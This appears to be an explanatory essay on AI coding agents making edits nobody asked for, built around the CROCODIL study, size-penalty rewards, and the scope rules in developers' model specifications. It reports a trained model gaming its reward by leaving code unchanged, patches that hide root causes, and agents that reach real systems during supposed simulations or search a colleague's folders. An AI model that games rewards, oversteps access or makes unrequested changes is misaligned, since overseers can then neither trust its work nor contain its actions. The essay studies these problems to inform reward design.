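Some excess edits come from models restyling code to suit their own habits. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) took functions from real Rust pull requests and had five models write their own versions. Each model then made the pull request's change to every version, including its own.

The four open models changed their own code less than code from other models in 14 of 16 pairings, though only seven differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the one closed model, did not show this pattern. In one example, a model that was asked for an unrelated change also renamed "tmp_dir" to "td" in a function that another model had written. Developers often switch between models, so unrequested edits like this may be common.

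Zhong and colleagues then trained the model that made the largest edits, Olmo3 7B, with a reward that multiplies a score for passing tests by a score for keeping the edit small. Its edits became roughly half as large. It also passed all the tests more often on code from the other four models, for example 19.1% of the time, up from 16.9%, on code by Qwen3.5. It did worse on its own code, falling from 24.1% to 20.3%.

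A detailed prompt telling the untrained Olmo3 7B to change only what the task required didn't consistently shrink its edits, unlike the clause in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The model solved few of these tasks, so it may have been too weak to follow the prompt.

### What the size penalty costs

The trained Olmo3 returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks, and the reward helps to explain why. Zhong and colleagues give 0.2 points if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behavior. They multiply the total by

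1 / (1 + 0.33 × D(model) / D(developer))

where D is the number of changed characters plus one, times the number of changed lines plus one. A fully correct edit of the same size as the developer's scores 1/1.33, or 0.75. An unchanged function that still builds and passes its old tests scores 0.6 before the size factor, which is close to 1 for anything but a tiny task. So it scores about 0.6 for doing nothing.

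If a failed edit breaks the build and scores 0, editing has a higher expected score than not editing only when the chance of success is above 0.6/0.75, or 80%. A correct edit with three times the developer's D scores 0.50, less than no edit. In practice the incentive not to edit was weaker, because the code built in only 19% to 37% of the cases where the trained model left it unchanged, presumably since the rest of the pull request had changed the code around it. Composer's editing fell for a similar reason.

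The trained model also left out changes that the task needed. Zhong and colleagues found that it often failed to update a renamed identifier throughout the function. In one task it kept an old error type that the pull request had replaced, while the untrained model made the substitution. A rename is easy but touches many places, so a penalty on size falls heavily on it.

Missed root causes are harder to detect. Suppose a sales report shows a wrong total because a shared function rounds badly. Changing one line in the report hides the error, while repairing the shared function takes fifteen lines. If the tests check only the report, both patches pass, and a size penalty favours the one-line patch, which leaves the fault in place for every other report. Planted bugs can't reveal this problem, because their smallest fix also removes the fault.

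A strong penalty can also favour a small, unreliable edit over a larger, more reliable one. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, a minimal edit that works 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.20 = −0.02 on average. An edit with an excess of 0.15 that works 90% of the time earns 0.9 × (−0.05) − 0.1 × 0.20 = −0.065. Training would push the model towards the minimal edit, which fails four times as often. Ke and colleagues' reward favours the larger edit, since a correct repair never loses more than 0.05.

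Size is also an imperfect measure of excess. When a reviewer checked 100 correct repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Ke and colleagues point out that measuring edits as a share of the program treats one changed line in three the same as ten in thirty, although the larger change takes longer to review. A penalty on total lines in an agent's patch would also discourage adding useful tests.

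Length penalties for text have the same weakness, because they penalize every word, whether or not the reader needed it. Comparing code with a minimal fix avoids much of the problem, but a request for a new feature has no minimal fix to compare with. None of these rewards counts tool calls, borrowed passwords or deleted files, so an agent could get the full reward for a one-line patch even if it searched a colleague's folders to write it.

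### Developers' written rules on scope

Written rules can cover what a line count can't, because they refer to what the user wanted. OpenAI replaced its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions.

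Four of the changes concern an agent's footprint:

- The section on controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. It used to be a root-level rule, which only OpenAI can change.
- A root-level rule tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test.
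- The model must not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly.
- The model should check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection, or when it sees a new opportunity that the user might want.

The rule about simulations addresses incidents like those Anthropic reviewed, in which models in a supposed simulation reached real systems. Mowshowitz regrets that the side-effects section now has lower status, though he reports an AI model's view that the change matters little in practice because of what users could already do.

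OpenAI also warns against optimising for immediate approval and against acting on a private guess about what someone "really" wants. In the bug example, an agent that expects the refactor to be needed should suggest it and let the user decide.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic similarly asks Claude to stay within the scope of what it has been asked and authorised to do. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. Anthropic thinks pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a potentially destructive action.

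By these rules, an agent that fixes the "<" and mentions the awkward function in its summary scores higher than one that reorganises the function. A rater who sees only the two patches might well prefer the reorganised version.

### How rules reach the raters

Preference data reflects the instructions that raters receive as well as their tastes. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters that a helpful answer isn't overly long or rambling. When it later published its first *Model Spec* in 2024, it planned to use the document as guidance for the people who create its preference data. Anthropic says its constitution is crucial to training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but acknowledges that the behaviour won't always match it.

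Much less is public about how raters and AI judges apply rules on scope. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the *Model Spec*. These tests can show that a model breaks a rule, but not whether its raters overlooked the rule, disagreed with it or never saw a case where it applied.

Instructions could matter a great deal, because raters' own preferences are slight. Suppose 55% of raters would choose the large bug fix if left to themselves. The developer then tells them to reject unrequested refactors, and a share g of them do so whatever their taste. The large fix now wins this often:

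0.55 × (1 − g)

The large fix loses its majority once g, the share of raters who follow the rule, passes about 9%. If 30% of raters follow the rule, the large fix wins 38.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, an agent that started out choosing each fix equally often would then write the large one about 1% of the time after training, compared with 88% without the rule.

That calculation assumes that raters can recognise a refactor as unrequested, which requires seeing the patch and knowing something about the project. AI judges can read patches more cheaply than human raters, but in Mokhova and colleagues' tests, AI models often picked code that contradicted the description they preferred. An AI judge might therefore agree with a rule against unrequested changes and still prefer a patch that breaks it.

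Instructions to raters also make published preference data harder to interpret. If raters prefer large fixes in one company's data and smaller ones in another's, they may have the same tastes but different guidelines. Developers could separate the effects of taste and guidelines by having two groups rate the same pairs, one with the rule on scope and one without it.
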